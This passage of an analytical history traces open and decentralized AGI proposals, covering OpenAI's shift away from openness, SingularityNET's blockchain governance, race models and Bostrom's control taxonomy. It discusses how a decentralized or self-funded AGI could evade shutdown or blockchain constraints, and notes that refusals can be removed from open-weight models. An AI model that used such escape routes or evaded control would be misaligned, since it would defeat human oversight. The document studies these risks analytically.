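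Mathematics suits a machine working alone, because a computer can check a proof without looking at the world. An AI that develops drugs or negotiates treaties has to find out how bodies and governments respond, so Heylighen's point about contact with the world applies more strongly there. But robots and automated laboratories could supply some of that contact without giving the public any control.

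According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Kurzweil thought fostering good values in society was the best available precaution, because AGIs integrated with society would be more likely to reflect them. Models do pick up values from their training text, including bad ones that developers then try to train out.

However, most of this dependence on human writing is in the past. Heylighen reasoned that the global brain would cease to exist if people stopped using it. But if everyone stopped writing online tomorrow, existing models would keep what they had learned, though future models would have less to learn from.

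## OpenAI's founding and its retreat from openness

The proposals of 2008 to 2012 had very little funding, and Goertzel was still asking for $25 million in 2010. On 11 December 2015, a group of researchers and technology investors announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. They hoped to make AI safer by spreading it widely.

OpenAI's co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, directed the research, and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. OpenAI (2015) said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", that it would encourage its researchers to publish, and that it would share any patents with the world.

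The word "safely" appears in only some copies of OpenAI's launch announcement. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute posted on launch day, *OpenAI Announced*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The word is missing from the text now on OpenAI's site and from a quotation from six days after the launch, so both versions may date from the first week.

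That quotation is in Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which also quotes the journalist Steven Levy's interview with the co-chairs. Musk said that some people favored many AIs and others a few, and that many was probably better. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought the real danger was a single AI far more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

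This is the builders' assumption about containment, and it fails in the same way against attacks that nobody can stop in time.

### How close it came to the earlier proposals

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' private emails, which became public through OpenAI's blog and Musk's later lawsuit. Together with the interview, the emails allow a fairly detailed comparison.

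| Question | Proposals of 2008 to 2012 | OpenAI's founders, 2015 and 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone stop AGI? | Goertzel and Pitt thought an effective ban very unlikely | Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not" |
| Who should build it? | A careful, open team that starts early | Somebody other than Google, and before Google |
| Why spread it? | Hibbard feared that a small group would rule everyone else | Musk feared that Google's laboratory DeepMind would |
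| What stops a dangerous AI? | Other AGIs of similar power and decent ethics | Many AIs in the hands of mostly good people |
| How open should the work be? | Hibbard thought designers owed the public their designs | Open at first, with the board's consent needed to release anything that might endanger humanity |
| Where do its values come from? | Teaching, stable goals and a blend of human values | The will of each user |

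Goertzel and Pitt differ most from OpenAI's founders on values. Goertzel and Pitt saw having many AGIs as a backup to good ethics. OpenAI's founders wanted safety research too, but when they argued publicly for distributing AI widely, they treated it as a tool that does what its owner wants.

Nobody in the published emails mentions Goertzel, Pitt or Hibbard. That isn't conclusive, since the released copies have gaps and the founders also talked by phone and in person. But Bostrom is a likelier source for their worries, since Musk, Altman and others involved had read him, according to Alexander. The case for open source was also familiar to anyone who worked in software. On this evidence, OpenAI's plan resembled the earlier ones but was not derived from them.

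### Alexander's objection

Alexander opened with a fable set in the 1920s. A group of elites fears that one country will monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts and send instructions to every household. A small mistake in construction makes the bomb blow up half the planet, so within a week nothing is left.

He thought OpenAI was wrong to focus on Dr. Evil, because if Dr. Evil could control a superintelligence, somebody would at least have solved the problem of control. He instead imagined a race between "Dr. Good", who tests an AI for as long as it takes, and "Dr. Amoral", who skips the testing. Dr. Amoral works faster, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything before the testing is finished, Dr. Amoral can download the AI and switch it on.

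His verdict on openness depended on how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to control.

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Openness helps, because nobody can monopolize AI | People have time to correct many similar AIs, but careless groups can skip the testing |
| **Fast takeoff** | Openness may hand Dr. Evil an unbeatable lead | The least careful group launches first, and nobody can correct the result |

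Alexander leaned toward a fast takeoff. He imagined a scale of intelligence based on how much evolutionary work each animal took, with cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99, *Homo erectus* at 99.9 and modern humans at 100. Almost everything that matters to people happens in the last tenth of a point. He suggested that once researchers had the basic principles, the rest might only require simulating more neurons.

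He was partly right, since much of the progress after 2015 came from making neural networks larger. But each larger network cost more money and took time to build, so people could watch AI improve over several years. His example of a hard takeoff was an AI as smart as a cow on 1 January that had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February and started building a ring around the sun. Nothing that abrupt has happened, so the slow half of the table has been more relevant so far, though a faster stage could still come later.

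Even in a slow takeoff, Alexander doubted that openness would prevent anything terrible. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and rivals had overtaken Microsoft despite its hold on personal computers. Governments also break up companies that grow too strong. A company could outgrow a government only if its AI improved too quickly for anyone to react, he argued, and in that case publishing the research would be reckless.

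This argument is a good reply to the fear of an ordinary monopoly but a weaker one to Hibbard's fear, because a company could also gain power gradually by influencing the government that is supposed to restrain it. It doesn't cover a government that wants the monopoly for itself.

### What the founders meant by "open"

On 2 January 2016, somebody sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay, warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour. In the published exchange, Sutskever accepted the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. "Open", he wrote,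 meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

In December 2015, Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. But he had written to Musk in November that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016, Brockman prepared an answer for *Wired* saying that it might eventually be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The founders' doubts were therefore not much of a secret, though Altman's promise to Levy was much simpler than what they believed.

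The email supports OpenAI's later claim that it always expected to close for safety reasons. It also shows that openness was partly a way to recruit researchers. OpenAI could not match the salaries at the biggest companies, and many researchers wanted to publish. OpenAI (2024) quoted Sutskever's email in the main text of a reply to Musk, but ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment.

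Sharing the benefits of AI is also very different from sharing AI. Altman's argument about bad actors requires that people be able to resist whoever built the original AI. They can use their own copies to do that, but if they have only a service, its owner can withdraw it. A company that kept the science to itself and gave everybody the benefits might be generous, but it would have the concentrated power that OpenAI set out to prevent.

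### What it cost to compete

In 2017, the founders realized how much computing power they would need. In June, Sutskever told Musk that a university had until recently been able to compete with Google, because a large cluster of computers let a company run more experiments but not bigger ones. He said researchers could now combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, and the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware.

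He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a new company's chips. This is hard to reconcile with spreading AI evenly. The founders had concluded that they had to be near the front of AI development to prevent a monopoly, but a plan for getting there looked much like a plan for their own monopoly.

The same problem came up when they argued over who would run OpenAI. They all thought it needed a for-profit company to raise money, and Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control. On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman they couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk ended the discussions that day and left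 the board in February 2018.

The nonprofit raised far less than the $1 billion it had been pledged. OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. For a few weeks the founders considered selling digital tokens to the public, but members of the safety team were worried and Musk thought a sale would ruin OpenAI's credibility.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, argued against openness on commercial grounds. He wrote to Musk in January 2018 that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could immediately copy any new algorithm and run it on far more computers. Bostrom had warned that this would happen if computing power was the bottleneck. Karpathy's argument also complicates Hibbard's reply to Alexander that few institutions could afford to build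 human-level AI. If Hibbard was right, few institutions could make full use of what OpenAI published, and the most obvious beneficiary was Google, the company OpenAI hoped to restrain.

### From the Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The draft that Altman had sent Musk promised broadly distributed benefits. Its section on cooperation said that OpenAI still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce publication, and the final version kept that forecast. This made Sutskever's private definition of "open" official policy. The Charter gave only safety as the reason for publishing less, although Altman was already discussing investments with companies that wanted access to the technology.

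In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth that size. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A company that was only protecting a product would have had no reason to release the full model, so GPT-2 is the best example of a delay for safety.

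When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, customers could use it over the internet but could not download it. OpenAI explained that the income would pay for research, that few people could afford to run such a large model anyway, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the service. Microsoft had invested $1 billion the year before and soon obtained an exclusive license to the underlying technology. The safety reason was sound, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. But OpenAI's business now depended on keeping its models to itself, so it had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to withhold them.

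When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI withheld its size, design, training data, training method and the computing power used. Its technical report cited the "competitive landscape" and safety. Sutskever told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at that point, and that safety would matter more later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much. In 2016 he had called sharing everything the right strategy for the short term, so he had changed his mind about how long OpenAI should do it.

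Hiding GPT-4's size did little to protect the public, because nobody could run the model without its weights. Withholding the training method might have slowed careless developers, but it also kept outside researchers from studying how the model's behavior arose.

### Open weights again

Competition later pushed OpenAI back toward openness. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. Altman then wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed.

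On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, after postponing them for further safety tests. To imitate what a malicious user might do, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They judged that it still fell short of the level OpenAI treats as high risk. This was a much better test than checking whether the model refused harmful requests, since users can remove refusals.

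Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable, closed model. OpenAI was giving away a model good enough to compete with other free ones while selling access to its best. That policy makes commercial sense, and it also makes sense on safety grounds, because defenders get the strongest model before everyone has a copy of something similar.

### Who gets the proceeds

Once OpenAI stopped sharing its science, its promise to share the benefits depended heavily on who owned the company. In March 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. To protect the mission, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained in the draft announcement that it would need billions of dollars, which it had been unable to raise as a charity.

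In October 2025 the company removed the caps and became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. By 2026 the Foundation owned 22.5% of the company.

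As a simplified example, suppose investors put in $1 billion with returns capped at 100 times that amount, and the company eventually pays out $1 trillion. Under the cap, investors get $100 billion and the nonprofit gets $900 billion. With a 22.5% share instead, the nonprofit gets $225 billion. It does better with the share only if the total payout is below about $129 billion. The real terms were more complicated, since later investors had lower caps and the Foundation can receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. But the cap was designed for the case Hibbard had worried about, in which AGI makes its owners extremely rich.

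### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, dropped the case and sued again in federal court that August. Fortune (2024) reported that in his complaint he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. At the trial in April 2026, his lawyer told the jury that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity whose mission was "safe, open development" of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

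Musk's own emails made this case hard to argue. He had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science, and in 2017 he had wanted to own most of a for-profit version. OpenAI also points out that he founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. All this makes Musk an unconvincing defender of openness, though it doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The finding covered his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Local News Matters explains that the claim against Microsoft for assisting the breach failed along with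 them.

The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge warned that the appeal might be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury on such questions. The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to bind an AGI project to openness. The founding announcement was vague enough for both sides to quote, and the only person to bring its meaning before a jury lost because he sued too late.

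### A balance or a race

Musk helped found OpenAI because he thought DeepMind might win alone. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. That victory hasn't happened as of late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and Chinese companies release open models that are some months behind. People who feared a single dominant AI can reasonably count this as a success, although Facebook, Baidu and others were already investing heavily in AI and might have challenged Google anyway.

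*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues instead that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by giving it a credible competitor, and so a reason to hurry. It also argues that by publishing its results, OpenAI made it easier for other competitors to appear, some of whom might care less about safety.

Later events fit this reading well. Google kept its capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public, partly because its mistakes could hurt Google's reputation. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Google released a rival within months. Disputes within OpenAI also produced competitors. Former employees who disagreed with its direction founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI, and Sutskever left to start Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each could argue that the world needed another careful project, as Musk and Altman had in 2015.

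The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how this can add up. Take again the case in which each team knows only its own capability, with a maximum of 2 and complete enmity between teams. A lone team has nobody to race and takes every precaution. With *n* teams, where *n* is at least two, each sets its safety level at its capability divided by *n*, and the average risk of disaster is

1 − 2/(*n* + 1).

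That is 33% with two teams, as before, but 50% with three and 67% with five. Each new team makes a careful team more likely to lose, so they all take fewer precautions, including the newcomer that joined to be careful.

But the model has a single winner, so it can't represent the outcome OpenAI's founders hoped for, in which several projects survive and restrain one another. It also assumes extreme hostility between teams. If teams mind a rival's success less, they have less reason to cut corners.

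The founders foresaw a race. In January 2018, Brockman wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This is a more practical answer to the race than anything in Goertzel and Pitt's paper, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's values are good enough and whether AGI is that close, and in late 2026 it is still competing.

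## Decentralized AGI ventures

While OpenAI was becoming a company with shareholders and a product to protect, Goertzel was trying to build an AGI that nobody could own. In the late 1990s he ran Webmind, a company that tried to spread a thinking system across the internet. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) recounts that he already thought decentralized control would keep early AGIs away from "centralized entities with narrow goals". In 1995 he posted a web page announcing a future run for president on a "decentralizationist" platform, though he was too young to stand at the time.

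### The case for openness in 2015 and 2016

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the fear of AGI respectable. In a long reply with a similar title, Goertzel (2015) found nearly all the book's core ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier writing. He thought Yudkowsky had just stated them more bluntly, including the idea that it might be best for a small elite to develop advanced AI in secret.

Goertzel repeated his 2010 complaint that people discuss arguments that a disaster is possible as if they showed it was likely. His newer objection was that Bostrom and Yudkowsky pictured every AI as a reward maximizer. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" described by global brain researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, in which a mind keeps reorganizing itself along with its surroundings and its goals come and go.

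This is less comforting than Goertzel intended, because a mind whose goals come and go can also lose its concern for people. He and Pitt had recommended a stable hierarchy of goals three years earlier for that reason. Goertzel also conceded that he expected significantly fewer than the 16 years Kurzweil had put between human-level AI and the singularity, which would leave a community of AGIs less time to catch a rogue.

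In the 2016 blog post *Transparent AGI*, he wrote that a trustworthy group might be right to keep its method secret if AGI depended on one simple trick. But he expected AGI to emerge from many components over years of work. Because employees change jobs, a half-finished system would leak from any big company's laboratory, and he doubted that governments would do better, because of spies. He also thought a diverse open community would build a sounder AGI than a company whose commercial goals made it overlook some risks. He admitted that he had no decisive argument.

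He was about half right on leaks. Ideas have spread quickly between AI companies, but engineers who change jobs normally leave behind the model's weights and the data center that runs them. His reply to people who expected big companies to buy every small rival has held up less well. He wrote that some developers were too idealistic to be bought and others were already rich, "like the folks behind OpenAI", but OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft three years later.

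### A market where programs hire one another

Goertzel launched SingularityNET in 2017 with David Hanson, whose company makes the humanoid robot Sophia. SingularityNET is a market for AI services that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check. Buyers pay in tokens, digital units that people can also trade. The first token sale was 400% oversubscribed, according to VentureBeat.

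The white paper, which Bitcoin Magazine quoted, promised that AI agents could "exchange work and subcontract". A purchase goes roughly like this:

1. A developer lists an AI service in a registry.
2. A customer, who may be a person or another program, puts tokens into escrow.
3. The service does the work, hiring other services if it needs them.
4. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, releases the payment.
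5. The customer rates the service, and a poor rating costs the developer business and possibly voting rights.

Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET* summarizes the governance plan in the white paper. Token holders would vote, but only votes from those with a good enough reputation would count, and the SingularityNET Foundation would have to approve every change. Voters would also set tokens aside for "benefit tasks", such as research on curing a disease.

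Much of this resembles the earlier proposals. The ratings are a commercial version of AGIs checking one another, and the votes and benefit tasks give people around the world some say, as the global brain was supposed to. The resemblance to open-source AGI is weaker, because the protocol is open but developers can sell services without showing anyone the code behind them. Ratings also measure customer satisfaction, so a service that gives a customer something harmful they wanted may still be rated highly.

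*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) presents Goertzel's safety claim as a hypothesis that a democratic, decentralized basis is more likely to produce AGIs flexible and reflective enough to develop advanced ethics. Nobody has tested this, and a test would require at least two AGIs.

### Hyperon and the Alliance

The AGI was supposed to come from OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog almost from scratch. Hyperon keeps OpenCog's store of knowledge, the Atomspace, but lets different parties own different parts of it, and has its own programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel and colleagues believed that human-level AGI would "defy achievement" by simple designs such as the large language models of 2023.

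In March 2024, SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai, which builds software for AI agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. They planned to merge their tokens into one. Fetch.ai's announcement, *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), anticipated a total market value of $7.5 billion for the tokens, which is not the amount of money available to researchers. CUDOS, which supplies computing power, joined later.

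Ocean Protocol left the Alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET in October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean wanted independent control of its token. Hayes (2026), in *Beyond the Token Merger*, adds that Ocean accused Fetch.ai of pressing it to convert its treasury and called the Alliance's governance slow and heavy, which its former partners disputed. On 4 November, Fetch.ai's side sued Ocean and its founders in New York. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, the complaint alleges that Ocean promised to reserve about 700 million tokens for its community and then converted and sold them.

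The remaining members are still building their own blockchain, ASI:Chain. SecurityBrief Asia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025) described it as in development that November. In mid-2026 it was still being tested, with a full launch planned for late that year. The Alliance's best-known recent backing is a $500 million facility for holding the token, announced in June 2025 by Interactive Strength, a fitness equipment company. The facility supports the token's price but doesn't fund work on AGI.

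### Does spreading the hardware prevent a takeover?

According to The Innovator (2017), the design is meant to prevent any single party from controlling the network by having many computers process the transactions together. This protects against a raid on one building or the failure of one company, but not against whoever controls the software that all the machines run.

Nor does it stop someone from buying control. On Fetch.ai's blockchain, token holders lock up tokens ("stake" them) behind the computers that approve new entries. In networks of this type, more than a third of the stake is enough to halt the record, and more than two thirds is enough to decide what goes into it. Hayes reports that holders had staked about 557 million tokens. A newcomer would therefore have to add *x* tokens, where

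*x* / (557 million + *x*) = 1/3,

which gives about 279 million. The analysis firm Bubblemaps, whose figures Unchained reported, traced Ocean's conversion of its own tokens into about 286 million of Fetch.ai's. One departing member had thus held enough to halt the record, if it had staked them all. At the price those figures imply for October 2025, about 44 cents, the 279 million tokens would cost $124 million, though buying so many would push the price up. Deciding what goes into the record would take about 1.1 billion tokens.

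These sums are small beside the budgets of leading AI companies, and an AGI good at making money might raise them by itself. If the AGI itself is taking over, people will find it harder to stop if its hardware is in many countries.

In practice, the network also has centralized parts. *Fetch.ai* (2025), the company's architecture paper, explains that searches for agents run on a centralized copy of the registry because this is faster. SingularityNET made the same compromise.

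### Who holds the votes?

In October 2023, SingularityNET's token holders elected a council to plan how the SingularityNET Foundation would give up control. The council's *Decentralization Blueprint* reports that fewer than 100 people voted in that election. The Foundation managed all the wallets, only the Foundation could call a vote, and it held so many tokens that the council thought it could control the results.

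*AGIX digital asset info*, from the Korean exchange Coinone in July 2023, gives a rough idea of the holdings. It assigns 50% of tokens to the Foundation's wallet and 30% to a grant program whose wallet the Foundation also managed, though the split may cover only newly issued tokens.

A party can win with far less than half the tokens, because most holders don't vote. If it holds a share *f* of the tokens and a fraction *t* of the others vote, its share of the votes cast is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*t*). Major changes at SingularityNET needed 65% of the vote.

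| Tokens held by one party | 5% of the others vote | 10% vote | 20% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 53% | 36% |
| 20% | 83% | 71% | 56% |
| 50% | 95% | 91% | 83% |

The Foundation negotiated the merger in private, announced it, and then asked for a yes-or-no vote while the constitution of the combined body was still unpublished. The council publicly opposed the Foundation's position. Fetch.ai held its own votes. In its vote on bringing in SingularityNET's token, 99.55% voted yes on a turnout of 43.79%, just above the required 40%, according to Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024).

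Hibbard feared that the rich would use AI to rule everyone else. Votes that people can buy don't address that fear, and people who own no tokens, which is nearly everybody, have no vote.

### Can anyone withdraw a faulty system?

Techopedia lists as an advantage of SingularityNET that no one entity can "control or take away access". This helps developers who fear censorship, but it also means nobody can recall a dangerous AGI.

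This matters little at present, since developers can switch off services that run on their own servers and the Foundation can drop a service from its marketplace. Both safeguards exist because the network is less decentralized than its founders want. If the founders succeed in decentralizing it further, withdrawing a service might require a vote, which could take days. Fetch.ai's merger vote stayed open for five.

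Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, argued that blockchains could solve this problem. Smart contracts would enforce rules faster than people can react. Existing AGIs would have to agree, through the blockchain, before anyone could unlock the next generation. The community could also deny resources to an offender. Carlson admitted that the scheme could not solve some dangers, such as when somebody already has the means to do harm.

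The scheme works only on AGIs that need the blockchain. A contract can withhold a payment or a decryption key, but an AGI with a decrypted copy of itself and its own computers needs neither. Blockchain entries are also very hard to alter later, but that doesn't help if they were false when recorded.

### Agents on paper and agents at work

According to Hayes, Fetch.ai has advertised 2.7 to 3 million agents. In early 2026, Dey and Viradecha audited Agentverse, the Alliance's platform for hosting agents, in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* and cited a registry count of just over 36,000. Fetch.ai's figure apparently includes simple marketplace listings. Of about 204 documented functions that outside programs could call, 29 worked fully with standard credentials and another 15 needed special ones. Dey and Viradecha listed 62 missing capabilities and found few built-in controls on what agents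 do, but they still considered Agentverse one of the most complete platforms of its kind.

Registration also doesn't guarantee that an agent does anything. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) raises this problem for ERC-8004, a separate system that gives agents portable identities. On each blockchain where it runs, ERC-8004 also keeps public feedback about agents and independent reviews of their performance. People adopted it quickly without knowing whether the registered agents worked or whether their reputations meant anything.

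The council judged that SingularityNET's own marketplace had "almost no community buy-in" in 2024, and many developers who took its grants never used its tools. Hayes reports that the Alliance's network processed over 34 million transactions in 2025, but a transaction can be a token transfer that involves no AI.

No independent test appears to put Hyperon near the leading language models. In September 2026 the AGI Society, which Goertzel once chaired, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Goertzel and colleagues' doubts about language models look much weaker than they did in 2023.

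### Training a model across the internet

Prime Intellect, an American startup with no tie to Goertzel, worked on the more basic problem of training a large model on chips in different places. Developers normally keep the chips together because they must exchange huge amounts of data after every step. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 chips across three continents. Each site trained its own copy of the model for about 100 steps before the sites combined their changes. The sites also compressed those changes to a quarter of their size, for a combined cut in data traffic by a factor of about 400.

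INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have more than a trillion. It was trained on a trillion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10^22 operations. California's transparency law begins to apply at 10^26 operations, roughly 1,700 times as many.

Prime Intellect's later INTELLECT-3, from November 2025, has 106 billion parameters. But to get this stronger model, the company went back to training at a central site, starting from a Chinese open model and doing its own training on 512 chips in a single cluster.

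Scattered training would also make a halt harder to enforce, since enforcement relies mainly on inspectors finding large data centers. It doesn't divide control of the resulting model either. Each INTELLECT-1 site held a complete copy of the model, so any one of them could have kept it.

### Goertzel's answer to "everyone dies"

When Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Goertzel replied with the essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He argued that people will shape an AGI's values by building it, teaching it from human culture and giving it work to do among humans, so it will not be a random pick from all possible minds. He also argued that open, decentralized development will further improve the odds of a good outcome. In 2026 he was still linking AGI to decentralized infrastructure. Hayes quotes him calling it a "non-coincidence" that MeTTa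 is the language of both his AGI's reasoning and ASI:Chain's contracts.

Goertzel is right that AGI won't be a mind picked at random. But a process can shape a mind without giving it the goal the process selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares point to evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced people who use contraception. Goertzel needs a reason to think that teaching will do better. He also has a stake in the answer, since the ventures he leads benefit if others believe him.

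The council's criticism is harder for him to dismiss, because its members shared his belief that beneficial AGI has to be decentralized. They wrote in 2024 that SingularityNET was putting more and more money into development and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety", and that nobody oversaw the safety of the Foundation's decisions about AGI. They argued that open code and a blockchain could not replace including the people AGI will affect. Jengar (2024), in *SingularityNET (AGIX) Releases Final Supervisory Council Progress Update*, reported that SingularityNET thanked the council, disagreed with it on several points and would take time to absorb its findings.

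## Limiting what an AI can do or shaping what it wants

SingularityNET's token votes, Goertzel's robot guardian and Hibbard's petition have the same aim but little else in common. Three classifications published between 2014 and 2019 make them easier to compare because they show whether a proposal acts on a machine, on the people building it or on everyone who might build one.

### Bostrom's two classes

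In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom started from two problems of trust. The first is that the sponsor of an AI project has to get the developers to do what the sponsor wants. Bostrom thought ordinary management could deal with this "principal–agent problem", as economists call it, through background checks, careful records of software changes, and independent auditors. The second, the "control problem", is that the developers have to get the machine to do what they want. Ordinary methods fail here because good behavior in testing proves little. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), one of a series of blog posts on the book, notes that the engineers are creating the precursor to a superintelligence, and Bostrom thought they had to solve the control problem before the machine became superintelligent.

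He divided the possible methods into two classes. Capability control limits what the machine can do:

- Confinement ("boxing") restricts the machine's contact with the outside world.
- Incentives make it worth the machine's while to cooperate.
- Limited ability ("stunting") keeps the machine slower or less informed than it could be.
- Automatic shutdown ("tripwires") stops the machine when a test detects something dangerous.

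Motivation selection shapes what the machine wants:

- With stated goals ("direct specification"), programmers write down the rules or values it should follow.
- Modest goals ("domesticity") make it want to act only on a small scale.
- With learned or extrapolated values ("indirect normativity"), programmers give it a way to work out what people would want, instead of the answer.
- Augmentation starts with a mind that already has good motives, such as a person's, and makes it smarter.

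Bostrom didn't rank these methods, because a weak one may still be worth adding to a strong one. A project could confine a machine and also try to make it unwilling to escape.

### Two schemes with other purposes

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their survey before Bostrom's book came out. They wanted to map everything people had suggested, including doing nothing, and divided the proposals into societal measures, external constraints on an AGI and internal constraints built into its design.

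External and internal constraints roughly match Bostrom's two classes. One mismatch is that Sotala and Yampolskiy count a built-in reluctance to self-improve as an internal constraint, although its purpose is to keep the machine weak enough to control from outside. Some of their societal measures also have counterparts in Bostrom's scheme, since he treats integrating AIs into society as an incentive method and enhancing human minds as augmentation, but others, such as regulating research, have none. Sotala and Yampolskiy explained that measures like regulation matter because it isn't enough for some AGIs to be safe; someone also has to make nearly all the others safe or stop them from doing serious harm.

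Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, built a whole scheme around that requirement. A "local" solution makes one AI safe, while a "global" solution covers every AI on Earth. They judged that most of the measures in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey were local, and sorted the global ones mainly by how many AIs would eventually exist:

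- no AI, because people ban it or otherwise prevent it;
- one AI, which stops anyone from creating another;
- a net of AIs that police one another;
- humans inside AI, as enhanced people or as part of the system.

Turchin and colleagues wanted to find local and global solutions that are safe in combination. A method that works well on one machine can still be a terrible way to secure the world. Suppose an American laboratory builds an AI that obeys it perfectly. That protects the world only if something also prevents a dangerous AI in China, and if the American AI is used to do this, China could regard it as an act of war. Turchin and colleagues thought that a rival might even launch a preemptive nuclear strike to stop anyone from creating such an AI.

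### Where each proposal falls

The entries in Bostrom's column come from applying his definitions to the structural proposals, because his chapter on control doesn't discuss each one. Most entries in the other two columns follow the surveys' placements, and a dagger marks those inferred from a scheme's definitions. Goertzel and Pitt's nine methods are split across several rows because they belong to different classes.

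| Proposal | Bostrom | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Turchin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Motivation selection, in the Nanny itself | Internal constraint, also discussed under mass surveillance | One AI |
| Open-source AGI | Neither | Societal | Net of AIs, also listed under one AI |
| Ethical memory and teaching by stages | Motivation selection | Internal | Local† |
| Stable top goals, as in GOLEM | Motivation selection | Internal | Local† |
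| Slow self-improvement with human advice | Both, since a motive limits ability | Internal | Local† |
| Blended human values | Motivation selection | Internal | Local† |
| Building AGI early, alongside ethical theory | Neither | Societal | A way to influence the race† |
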